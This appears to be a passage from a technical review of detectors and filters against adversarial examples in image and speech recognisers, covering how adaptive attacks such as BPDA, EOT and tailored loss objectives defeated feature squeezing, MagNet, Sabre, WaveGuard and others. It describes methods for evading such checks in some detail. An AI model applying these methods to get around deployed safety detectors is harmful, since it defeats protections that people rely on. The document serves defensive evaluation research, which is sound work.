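He and colleagues tested this with three detectors that weren't designed to work together. Gong's is a separate network trained to distinguish adversarial images from legitimate ones. Metzen's is also a trained network, but it takes the classifier's internal activations as input instead of the image. Feinman's measures how similar the image's internal representation is to those of legitimate data. The combination rejects an image if any of the three does.

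The attack still succeeded, but its mean L2 distortion rose 64%, from 0.11 to 0.18. The detectors therefore made the attack harder, but a distortion of 0.18 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to less than 1/255 per colour value. It is also below the 0.214 that the same kind of attack needed against an undefended network in the feature-squeezing experiments, although the networks differ.

He and colleagues suggest that one reason is transfer between detectors. They took adversarial examples made to evade Metzen's detector and tested them on the other two. Gong's missed 51% of them and Feinman's missed 92%, so examples made to evade one detector often evaded the others too. If both rates cover the same images, at least 43% must have evaded both, since 51 and 92 add up to 143. With independent detectors the figure would be about 47%, so these two rates alone don't show that the detectors fail on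 the same images. Even so, an attacker who optimises against all three could start with many images that already evade them all, after targeting only Metzen's.

Combining detectors also raises the false-alarm rate. Three independent detectors that each reject 5% of legitimate images would together reject about 14%. To keep the total at 5%, the defender must limit each one to about 1.7%, which lets more attacks through. Choosing components that complement each other didn't prevent attacks either. He and colleagues broke both feature squeezing and an ensemble that combines specialist classifiers with a general one.

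### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the network instead of adding a check around it. During training, the defender repeatedly attacks the current network, then adjusts its weights so that it classifies the resulting images correctly. In symbols, the defender looks for weights w that solve

min_w E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(g_w(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Madry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner search. Xu and colleagues note that this made an MNIST network much more robust but worked less well on CIFAR-10. They add that adversarial training at least doubles the computation needed for training, and that its effect depends on how closely the training attacks resemble the real ones.

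Feature squeezing leaves the network unchanged, so a defender can combine it with adversarial training. Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST by rounding images to one bit before an adversarially trained network classified them. Against an attack with ε = 0.4, the combination classified 94.21% of images correctly, compared with 14.84% for the adversarially trained network alone. The experiment measured classification accuracy rather than detection, and the attack was static, meaning it did not adapt to the squeezing.

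Most of the gain probably comes from the rounding, which had already undone most of the BIM attack on an ordinary MNIST network at the slightly lower limit of 0.3. An attacker who knew about the rounding would concentrate on pixels between 0.1 and 0.9, the only ones that a change of 0.4 can push across the cutoff. Adversarial training might well help with those pixels, but this experiment can't show how much.

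### A verifier trained on adaptive attacks

The defender can also train the detector on attacks designed to evade it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do this with two networks. The classifier stays fixed, while the second network, called the verifier, starts as a copy of it and learns to check its predictions. Feature squeezing compares one network's predictions on two versions of an image, whereas this method compares two networks on the same image. The score is

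1 − (the verifier's probability for the classifier's predicted class),

and the detector rejects an image if its score is at or above a threshold. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of legitimate images exceed it.

To make a training example, the method picks a wrong class r and searches within an L∞ budget of 8/255 for an image u that minimises

CE(f(u), r) − CE(h(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r).

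Here f is the classifier, h is the verifier, y is the correct class, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct one. G is small when the classifier's internal activations resemble the activation signature of class r, the paper's term for the classifier's typical activation pattern for that class. After seven steps of this search, the verifier learns to give the resulting image its original label. It also learns to match the classifier's predictions on legitimate images.

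The researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of labelled photographs, and on SVHN, a set of house-number images. They optimised their L∞ attacks against both networks for 80 steps and their CW-style L2 attack for 160, compared with seven steps in training. For each test they collected 1,000 images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class, and repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

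The clearest evidence that the adaptive training helps comes from testing the detector without it. The share of successful PGD examples that got past the detector on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.80% to 99.80%, and the area under the curve (AUC) fell from 81.66% to 0.98%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so random guessing gives 50%. An AUC near zero means that the attack almost always made the adversarial image look less suspicious to the detector than the legitimate one.

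Four older detectors, two using the classifier's outputs and two using its internal features, did about as badly when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector's own score. On all three datasets, 97% to 100% of adversarial examples evaded them.

The signatures in the paper's title did not help detection. A verifier trained without them had a higher AUC under PGD on CIFAR-10 (83.24% against 79.10%) and let fewer attacks through (51.07% against 57.23%). The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on legitimate images, but on CIFAR-10 it was still only 85.70%, compared with 93.43% for the classifier. The lower accuracy does less harm than it would in ordinary adversarial training, because the classifier still makes the predictions and the verifier only decides whether to accept them.

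Attacks still bypass the repaired detector more than half the time on all three datasets. They reached their target class on at least 96.4% of attempts, so a bypass rate of 57% on CIFAR-10 means joint success on about 55% to 57% of attempts. The true figure could be higher, because all the attacks were targeted and an untargeted attacker has more wrong classes to choose from. Two further L∞ attacks gave almost the same bypass rate as PGD, but one of them finishes with the same 80 steps of PGD, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper also doesn't report how the results change with the weight that the attack puts on the verifier, although that weight made a large difference in the *TriScore* experiments.

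The protection largely disappeared when the attacker had an L2 limit instead. With a limit of 3.0, 95.63% of successful examples evaded the detector on CIFAR-10 and 94.53% on SVHN. These rates are partly due to the large limit, which is six times the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10. On STL-10 only 37.60% evaded the detector, but those photographs are normally 96×96 pixels, nine times as many as in CIFAR-10. If the researchers kept them at that size, the same limit allowed an average change of only about 5/255 per colour value, compared with 14/255 on CIFAR-10.

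## Which other image defences failed under adaptive attack?

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers used adaptive attacks to fully or partly defeat more than thirty image defences. Most had looked strong in the papers that introduced them. Several work much like feature squeezing, by simplifying the image or checking whether the prediction stays the same after a small change. The original tests missed the weaknesses for a few recurring reasons, including weak attacks and adaptive attacks aimed at the wrong goal.

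### Detectors that had faced only weak attacks

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. Their attacks were targeted and had no limit on perturbation size, so a stronger detector is one that forces the attacker to change the image more.

Six of the ten did much worse than claimed even against a static CW attack, because the original tests had used older and weaker ones. Metzen's detector, which reads the classifier's internal activations, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against static CW examples on CIFAR-10, the best version that Carlini and Wagner managed to train caught 81% and rejected 28% of legitimate images. (They found it hard to train, so a better version may be possible.)

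One detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel uses principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. It worked on MNIST because adversarial digits have unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to MNIST's image borders, which are almost always black and which attacks brighten slightly, rather than to a general property of adversarial examples. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and on them Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images.

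To attack detectors that are themselves networks, they turned the verdict "adversarial" into an extra class. If Z(x) holds the classifier's logits and D(x) is the detector's score, positive when it wants to reject the image, the extra class gets the logit

(D(x) + 1) · max_j Z(x)_j.

Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 8. A detector score of 0.25 gives the extra class a logit of 10, so the combined network predicts the extra class. A score of −0.25 gives the extra class a logit of 6, so the classifier's original prediction is kept. The attacker can then run the usual CW attack on the combined network, with no separate weight for the detector. The table gives the mean L2 distances for this and similar attacks.

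| Detector | Data | No defence | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse: extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong: separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen: network on internal activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Feinman: similarity to legitimate data | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Feinman: dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Feinman: dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.22 | 1.1 |
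| Li: 3×3 mean blur | MNIST | 2.05 | No increase |

The mean blur is effectively a squeezer. It replaces each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood before the network classifies the image. Blurring undid 80% of static CW examples. A static attacker who raised the confidence margin until the examples survived blurring needed three times the distortion. An adaptive attacker needed no extra distortion, because averaging is differentiable and acts as another layer of the network. Testing only with high-confidence static attacks would therefore have overstated the blur's strength threefold.

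Dropout held up best of the ten detectors, and is the only one that Carlini and Wagner say they did not completely break. It switches off random neurons, runs the network about 30 times and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of examples from their first adaptive attack, which used the extra class. It computes its score from probabilities, whose gradients vary by orders of magnitude, so no single weight in the attack suited the whole search. (Feature squeezing's L1 score has the same problem.) Carlini and Wagner then removed the score from the attack and instead required several random versions of the network to predict the target class, using logits. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but needed about five times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10, although the images still looked unaltered.

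### MagNet's secret autoencoders

MagNet compares predictions before and after its autoencoder, and also rejects images that the autoencoder reproduces badly. It passes every accepted image through an autoencoder before classifying it, to remove perturbations too small to detect. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) reports that the system correctly classified more than 99% of adversarial digits for nine of the ten static attacks tried on MNIST.

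Meng conceded that MagNet fails if the attacker knows its autoencoders. A Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack optimised against the autoencoder that cleans the images fooled the defence every time. MagNet therefore trains several autoencoders and picks one at random. Meng claimed security only against a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier and the design of the defence but not the autoencoders' parameters. In that setting, accuracy on CW examples was 80%.

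Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, kept to this threat model. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and searched for an image that would beat all of them:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σ_j f(R_j(x′)) + d · Σ_j max(D_j(x′) − τ_j, 0).

Here R_j(x′) is the image after the j-th autoencoder has cleaned it, f is the CW misclassification loss, and D_j and τ_j are a detector's score and threshold. The attackers set stricter thresholds than the real defender, rejecting 1% of legitimate images instead of 0.1%, so that their examples would pass the real detectors by a margin.

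The images then fooled the defender's autoencoders in 99% of attempts on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, each with a randomly chosen target. The mean L2 distance rose 37% on MNIST, from 1.64 to 2.25, and 50% on CIFAR-10, from 0.30 to 0.45, or about 2/255 per colour value. The autoencoders were trained to reproduce the same kind of image and were evidently too alike for the choice between them to protect much. Meng had argued that an attacker who couldn't predict the autoencoder would have to fool them all, and that more diversity would make this harder. Carlini and Wagner reconstructed the defence themselves for CIFAR-10, since the published code covered only MNIST.

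An adaptive attack also broke APE-GAN, a filter meant to remove adversarial perturbations, with 100% success. The filter made the perturbations larger: its output was about 35% further from the original images than the adversarial examples were.

### Transformations that hide the gradient

Guo and colleagues presented five image transformations as defences at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018. The network classifies only the transformed image, without comparing predictions. Feature squeezing also uses one of the transformations, bit-depth reduction. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and another method crops and rescales the image. Total-variation minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as possible, while image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

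Guo and colleagues reported that the strongest versions of their defence kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack they tried. Their attacks with full knowledge of the network failed, and they attributed much of this to random choices made at test time, which the attacker could not see.

Athalye and colleagues reproduced these results and attacked each transformation separately. They used BPDA for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, EOT for cropping, and the two together for total-variation minimisation and quilting, which are random and non-differentiable. With the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, the attacks reduced accuracy to 0% and made the network assign every image to the attacker's chosen class.

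The size of that budget is unclear because the paper's text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per colour value, or about 13/255, while its summary table gives 0.005, or about 1/255. The smaller figure fits better with the text's "normalised" distance of 0.01, which measures the change relative to the size of the image's colour values. Athalye and colleagues add that the defence might work better if the attacker did not know the full details of the quilting process.

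Thermometer encoding, from the same conference, is also related to rounding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that mark which levels the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) was 50%, or 80% with adversarial training. Those figures came from an attack written for the encoding, but adversarial examples made on a different network cut the 80% to 67%. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence should do at least as well as one without it, so the specially written attack was weak.

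Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce the encoded network's accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%. The encoded network had been trained against the weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

The robust sparse Fourier transform failed under adaptive attack even though it doesn't break gradients. It keeps only an image's strongest frequency components, to protect against attackers who change a few pixels by a lot. Its reported accuracy on MNIST was over 75% with 55 pixels changed, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. The original test checked whether the transform undid adversarial examples made for an undefended network. When Tramèr and colleagues instead ran the CW L0 attack through the transform, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a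 network with no defence.

### Attacks that didn't average over the randomness

The designers of several random transformations did test adaptive attacks, but handled the randomness badly. Xie and colleagues resize each ImageNet image at random and add random padding around it. Their strongest attack overfitted to the small, fixed set of patterns it was optimised against, and left 32.8% of images correctly classified. They dismissed an attack on a wider range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran one using EOT, which drew new patterns throughout the attack. It reduced accuracy to 0% with perturbations of up to 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the image was misclassified in all ten trials.

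ME-Net drops a large share of an image's pixels at random and estimates the missing values. Its designers attacked it using BPDA with many restarts, but computed each gradient from a single random choice of pixels. Their attack left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 15% by averaging gradients over 40 choices at every step. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, which is lower than the 40% or more that adversarial training alone achieves with the same kind of network.

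Mixup inference blends the input with other images, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and averages the logits over 15 blends. Its designers tested it by running several attacks on each image and averaging the finished perturbations, which is unlikely to work if none of the individual attacks does. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the complete procedure, following the average gradient over 15 blends at every step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 dropped from about 57% to 43.9%. The underlying network, already fairly robust, had 42.5% without blending, so almost none of the claimed improvement remained.

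### Adaptive attacks with the wrong goal

Four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied in 2020 include a detector for adversarial images. The designers' own attacks on these defences were usually weak because they optimised a poorly chosen objective.

*The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, describes a detector that resembles feature squeezing with random noise as the squeezer. The detector adds noise to the image and measures the average drop in the predicted class's logit lead over each rival class. A legitimate image might have a lead of 8 that noise reduces to 7, a drop of 1. A static CW example might start with a lead of 0.5 and end up 6 behind, a drop of 6.5. A PGD example might go from 40 to 25, a drop of 15, and the detector rejects it even though noise never changes its label.

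Roth and colleagues tested PGD combined with EOT. This favours images that keep their wrong label under noise, but does nothing to stop PGD from raising the confidence to abnormal levels. (Against feature squeezing, by contrast, high confidence helps the attacker.) Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different goal. They picked a legitimate image x_t from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²,

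where z is the vector of logits. An image that matches has an ordinary lead for its new class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the detector had claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks, it now caught 17%, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged this goal over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught nothing.

*A New Defense against Adversarial Images*, by Hu and colleagues, proposes a detector with two tests. The first adds noise to the image and computes essentially the same L1 score as feature squeezing, which catches images that barely cross into the wrong class. The second attacks the image and counts the steps needed to change the prediction, which catches images pushed too far into it. The paper tested the detector with an attack that added together four losses without separate weights, so one could easily dominate the others. The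 attack's version of PGD also left out the sign function, so its steps shrank with the gradient, which can be 10⁻⁵ or less when a network is confident.

Tramèr and colleagues made one adversarial image that was misclassified with very high confidence, then searched along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests. This avoided the combined loss. If an image failed the noise test, they moved away from the original, and if it took too many steps to change, they moved closer. Within the limits that Hu and colleagues had set, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections.

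Tramèr and colleagues initially expected a third detector, by Yin and colleagues, to survive. It trains a separate detector for each class to reject adversarial images from the other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier predicts the class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. Yin and colleagues' attack fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. But if the classifier predicts "truck", only the truck detector matters, so raising the ship detector's score wastes some of the allowed perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class first, raised only its detector's score, and repeated this for all nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and 5% false positives, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In the other version, which predicts the class with the highest detector score, accuracy fell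 from 55% to 37%.

The generative classifier of Li and colleagues combines three networks, four scoring terms and a detector. Standard attacks had failed to reduce its CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero, even with perturbations of 25/255. Every later step depends on features from an ordinary pretrained network, so Tramèr and colleagues made those features match the features of a legitimate image from another class. The attack fooled both the classifier and the detector every time at 8/255. On MNIST, with perturbations of 0.3, each adversarial digit succeeded 90% of the time. The classifier's random sampling is so noisy that it misclassifies unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time.

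The same study includes five image defences that neither transform the input nor detect attacks. All the figures are for CIFAR-10, with L∞ budgets.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% at 8/255 | 0% at 8/255 | Gradients valid only over tiny distances |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 | Numerically unstable gradients |
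| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 | Too few steps, and too small |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% at 0.031 | Under 0.5% at 0.031 | Standard loss unsuited to the network |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | Attack too short; gradients needed care |

### Traps, activations and a spatial transform

In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues used their selective and orthogonal attacks on four detectors that nobody had broken. For one of these, the Honeypot defence, static and adaptive results differed widely. During training, its designers plant traps, patterns of small squares that easily change the prediction, in the hope that attacks will find them. The detector then compares an image's internal activations with the typical activations for each trap. FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the FGSM images from legitimate ones almost perfectly, with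 an AUC of 0.994.

In the defence's own evaluation, stronger attacks had a joint success rate of 2% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.01. At the same budget, the orthogonal attack succeeded 100% of the time with random target classes and the detector set to a 5% false-positive rate. Even when the detector was set to reject half of all legitimate images, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the selective attack. The defence's designers confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

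Of the four detectors, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is the most similar to feature squeezing. It flags images whose predictions are unusually sensitive to a spatial transform, but an attacker with access to the detector can also optimise adversarial images to withstand the transform. Two of the others are Dense Layer Analysis, a network that inspects the classifier's activations, and SPAM, which uses statistics developed to find messages hidden in images. Dense Layer Analysis had a reported accuracy of 73.9% against the attack it handled worst. Bryniarski and colleagues report 0% classifier accuracy and an AUC below 0.5, worse than random guessing, for all four detectors.

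### Sabre and its four versions

Sabre filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its paper, accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the strongest earlier defence. It also reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. That accuracy is impossible, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same plain grey.

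Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the result to one line of the evaluation code. That line applied BPDA to a filter that already had a usable gradient, replacing that gradient with a poor one. Without the line, accuracy dropped to 0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On MNIST at 0.3, accuracy fell below 5% with the original seven attack steps and to 0% with 100 steps.

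Sabre's designers accepted this result and released new code that rounded the pixels first. They had written their own rounding function so that it would have a gradient, but almost everywhere that gradient led the attack away from adversarial examples. This time the attack needed BPDA. On CIFAR-10, where the code rounded to one decimal place, it succeeded on every image. Carlini had trained the network for this test himself, using the published code. When levels are 0.1 apart and colour values are spread evenly, a change of 8/255 can push only about 63% of the values across a cutoff, but that was enough for the attack to succeed.

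On MNIST, where the new code rounded every pixel to black or white, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, presumably still with a limit of 0.3. Carlini concludes that Sabre is worse than plain rounding, for which a 13% success rate was reported in 2017. But 13% matches Xu and colleagues' result for BIM, an attack that wasn't designed for rounding, so the two rates aren't comparable. The 21% is more useful as evidence of how often an attack designed for 1-bit rounding can beat it within 0.3, which the feature-squeezing experiments didn't establish. It suggests that rounding does protect digits at that limit, although the network was also adversarially trained, which probably helped.

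A third version rounded to eight levels inside the filter, using a formula much like a 3-bit squeezer's. The gradient was zero, so PGD made no progress and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini removed the rounding while making the adversarial images, put it back for the test, and got 0% accuracy on the designers' own CIFAR-10 network. The fourth version had no rounding, and standard PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. When Carlini reversed the direction of each step, accuracy fell to 4%, which is worse than random guessing. He does not establish why the gradient pointed backwards.

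### Defences that kept some of their robustness

Adversarial training is the main defence that did not fail. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for Madry and colleagues' version, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ perturbations of up to 0.031. The claim for a related method, cascade adversarial training, also held, but the claimed accuracy was only 16% at 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Training on L∞ attacks also gives only limited robustness against attacks under other norms.

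Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST digit with the nearest image that a generative network can produce, and it kept 55% accuracy against attacks with a root-mean-square change of 0.005. This result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the network can itself produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits unaltered and misclassify them. The real version alters them because its search is imperfect, so its errors seem to provide some of the protection.

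ME-Net also seems to have gained some robustness from training on incomplete images. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the random preprocessing and attacked only the network behind it, they could not get its accuracy below 10% at 8/255, whereas an ordinarily trained network usually drops to about zero. For Yin and colleagues' detectors, doubling the attack steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, which suggests that most of the remaining 37% is real robustness.

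### How attackers choose their targets

We can't estimate from these studies what share of all image defences would fail, because the attackers chose which defences to attack. Defences that look breakable, or whose papers make striking claims, attract more attention, and failed attacks are harder to publish than successful ones. Sabre is an extreme case, since its paper contained impossible results that gave people a reason to inspect the code.

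The larger studies selected defences more systematically. Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven detection papers to appear. Athalye and colleagues covered every defence accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, except two that came with proofs. They broke six of the remaining nine completely and one partly. This is the closest figure here to a failure rate, but it covers only one conference in one year.

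Tramèr and colleagues picked defences from three leading conferences. Each defence illustrated a different idea, and they skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. They report on every defence they picked, so they did not leave out any that held up. But a sample chosen for variety isn't representative of defences in general, and it undercounts flaws that many defences share.

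Nicholas Carlini is an author of all six attack papers discussed here, so their findings are not independent of one another. However, the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study confirmed that its results were accurate. Designers of new detectors also attack older ones, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did with four in 2026, although such designers have an interest in seeing the older detectors fail.

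## Do the same results hold for speech and text?

Xu and colleagues suggested that squeezing could extend beyond images, for instance by lowering the sampling rate of audio or correcting the spelling of text. Others have since built detectors and filters of this kind. On speech, adaptive attacks beat the simplest squeezers with little added noise, but they beat two squeezers that were more elaborate only when the noise was clearly audible. On text, the results described here come from static attacks, so they don't show whether squeezing withstands adaptive ones.

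### Comparing two transcripts

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. An adversarial example is then a recording that a person hears as one sentence and the recogniser transcribes as another. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, proposed a detector that transcribes each recording before and after simplifying it, and rejects the recording if the transcripts differ too much. The score is the character error rate,

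edit distance / length of the longer transcript,

where the edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other. "Turn left" and "turn lift" differ by one character in nine, which gives 0.11. "Turn left" and "turn right" are four edits apart and the longer has ten characters, which gives 0.40. The thresholds for one of the two recognisers ranged from 0.32 to 0.48, so some versions of the detector would accept the second pair even though the command has reversed.

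Hussain and colleagues tried five ways to simplify a recording, including quantization, resampling and filtering. Quantization rounds each sample of the waveform to 6 bits, as bit-depth reduction does with pixels. Resampling keeps 6,000 samples per second instead of 16,000 and fills the gaps by interpolation. Filtering turns down the lowest and highest frequencies.

The other two methods rebuild the speech from a compressed description. Mel reconstruction records the loudness over time of 80 frequency bands, which are spaced roughly as people hear pitch, and estimates a waveform that matches those measurements. Linear predictive coding (LPC) models the voice as a sound passing through a filter that represents the vocal tract. It keeps only the filter's settings for each 25-millisecond window and regenerates the speech by passing random noise through the filter.

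In the static tests, attackers altered 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection. Three attacks tried to make the speech recognizer output a chosen phrase, such as "browse to evil dot com". On an even mix of legitimate and adversarial recordings, every version of the detector classified 95% to 100% correctly. Accuracy fell to between 83% and 92% against a fourth attack, which used one noise pattern that garbles almost any speech. These figures may be slightly too high, because Hussain and colleagues chose the thresholds using examples of the same attacks, whereas feature squeezing sets its threshold using only legitimate inputs.

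### How much noise an adaptive attack needs

The adaptive attacker wants both transcripts to match a target phrase τ, and therefore minimises

ℓ(x + δ, τ) + ℓ(g(x + δ), τ), with ‖δ‖∞ < ε,

where g is the simplification and ℓ is a loss that falls as the transcript approaches τ. Each time both transcripts match τ exactly, the attack cuts the noise limit by a fifth and continues.

Hussain and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the gradients. Using the identity function for the backward pass worked against quantization and filtering but failed against LPC, where the detector caught every recording even when the noise was allowed to be louder than the speech. When they used a differentiable version of LPC instead, the attack succeeded with about an eighth of the noise, so the first failure was not evidence that LPC is robust.

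The table gives the results for the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. Audio samples range from −32,768 to 32,767, and the second column is the largest change to any sample, averaged over the recordings. Loudness is the peak of the noise relative to the peak of the speech, so at −20 dB the noise peaks at a tenth of the amplitude of the speech. For comparison, the background noise of a quiet room is about 31 dB below a person talking.

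| Simplification | Largest change | Loudness | AUC | Attempts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 | 1% or less |
| Quantization | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 | 3% or less |
| Resampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 | 0% |
| Mel, limit 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 | 91% |
| LPC, limit 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 | 72% |
| Mel, limit 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 | 68% |
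| LPC, limit 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 | 45% |
| Mel, limit 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 | 0% |
| LPC, limit 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 | 0% |

The last column follows from the published accuracies. In the static test, the resampling, Mel and LPC detectors made no errors on one of the attacks, so they raised no false alarms on the 100 original recordings. With the same recordings and thresholds, every error in the adaptive test must be a missed attack. (Quantization and filtering made a few errors in the static test, hence the ranges.)

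Hussain and colleagues count a detector as completely broken once its AUC falls to 0.5. By that standard, an attacker must add more than 25 times as much noise to break Mel reconstruction or LPC as to fool an undefended recogniser. But a detector can be of little use well before its AUC falls that far. At a limit of 1,000, LPC missed 55 of 100 attempts, and the recogniser transcribed 72 of the 100 altered recordings exactly as the target phrase. Between 27% and 55% of attempts therefore both evaded the detector and produced the exact phrase. None of the simplified copies produced the exact phrase, but the threshold of 0.38 allowed for many wrong letters.

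A better attack might also need less noise. With Mel reconstruction and a limit of 500, the altered recording itself produced the target phrase only 34% of the time, although a change of 81 is enough when there is no detector. The attack's two aims evidently conflicted, and it gave them equal weight throughout. The *TriScore* experiments on images showed that a different weight can change the result a great deal.

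Hussain and colleagues suggest that speech is harder to attack because the recogniser must produce every character of the phrase in order, on both the original and the simplified audio, whereas an attack on an image needs only one wrong label. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because it applies equally to filtering, which barely raised the noise an attack needed. The information that the simplification discards must matter too. To survive Mel reconstruction or LPC, a change has to alter the features that carry the speech.

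In the image experiments, strengthening an attack that ignored the detector was enough to get past feature squeezing. The same approach failed on speech when Hussain and colleagues took perturbations made for the undefended recogniser and scaled them up to 8,000. The Mel and LPC detectors still classified at least 97% of recordings correctly. The two tests are only roughly comparable, because scaling a perturbation is different from optimising for a higher confidence margin, as the image attacks did.

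### Other tests of audio transformations

In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) had already attacked defences that use transformations to clean a recording before transcription. Their adaptive attacks succeeded on 90% to 100% of recordings against downsampling, quantization and median smoothing.

Against quantization, however, the noise was loud, at −9.5 dB on Common Voice. The later attack by Hussain and colleagues was 27 dB quieter, about 1/23 of the amplitude, even though their rounding was coarser and they had to control both transcripts. This is probably because Yang and colleagues built the perturbation from whole rounding steps of 256, while a sample close to a cutoff needs a much smaller change to cross it. The Gumbel-softmax attack on images made rounding look more protective than it was in much the same way.

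Three later studies tested WaveGuard's transformations with attacks that were not optimised against them. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2021) used untargeted attacks, which aim only to make the transcript wrong. The attacks changed only the parts of a recording that people cannot hear because of louder sounds at nearby frequencies. The WaveGuard detector caught these attacks less often than it caught two earlier attacks.

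*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) included attacks played through the air, which need stronger perturbations. Quantization no longer worked against these attacks, and neither did LPC, one of the two strongest methods in Hussain and colleagues' tests. Resampling and Mel reconstruction still stopped most of them but considerably reduced sound quality.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, used a neural network to convert speech into features, altered the features, and generated a new waveform from them. They then cleaned the audio with WaveGuard before the recogniser Whisper-small transcribed it. The word error rate on English was 57%, against 7% for unattacked speech cleaned the same way. For an ordinary PGD attack, cleaning reduced the error rate from 61% to 15%. These results show that the feature changes survive cleaning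 much better than the PGD changes do, but not that they escape detection, because the transcripts before and after cleaning can both be wrong and still differ from each other. None of the three studies shows whether a better adaptive attack could beat Mel reconstruction or LPC with a quiet perturbation.

The comparison is difficult partly because audio has no agreed measure of distortion. Hussain and colleagues limit the largest change to any sample, Wu and Rajan use a model of hearing, and Liao and colleagues limit the change in the features to 10% of their overall size. Speech regenerated from altered features may differ from the original at almost every sample and still sound natural, so a limit designed for added noise poorly predicts what a listener would notice.

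Even results for speech recognition may not apply to speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) warns against assuming without careful tests that they do. By then, researchers had studied five transformations for speaker recognition, but only against a few attacks, none adaptive.

### Cutting the recording short

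Yang and colleagues proposed a detector that transcribes the first half of a recording and compares the result with the corresponding part of the full transcript, without filtering or rounding the sound. The two transcripts mostly agree for ordinary speech. In one of their adversarial examples, the recogniser transcribed the whole recording as "hey google" but its first half as "he is". The detector's AUC against static attacks was about 0.93 on two speech collections.

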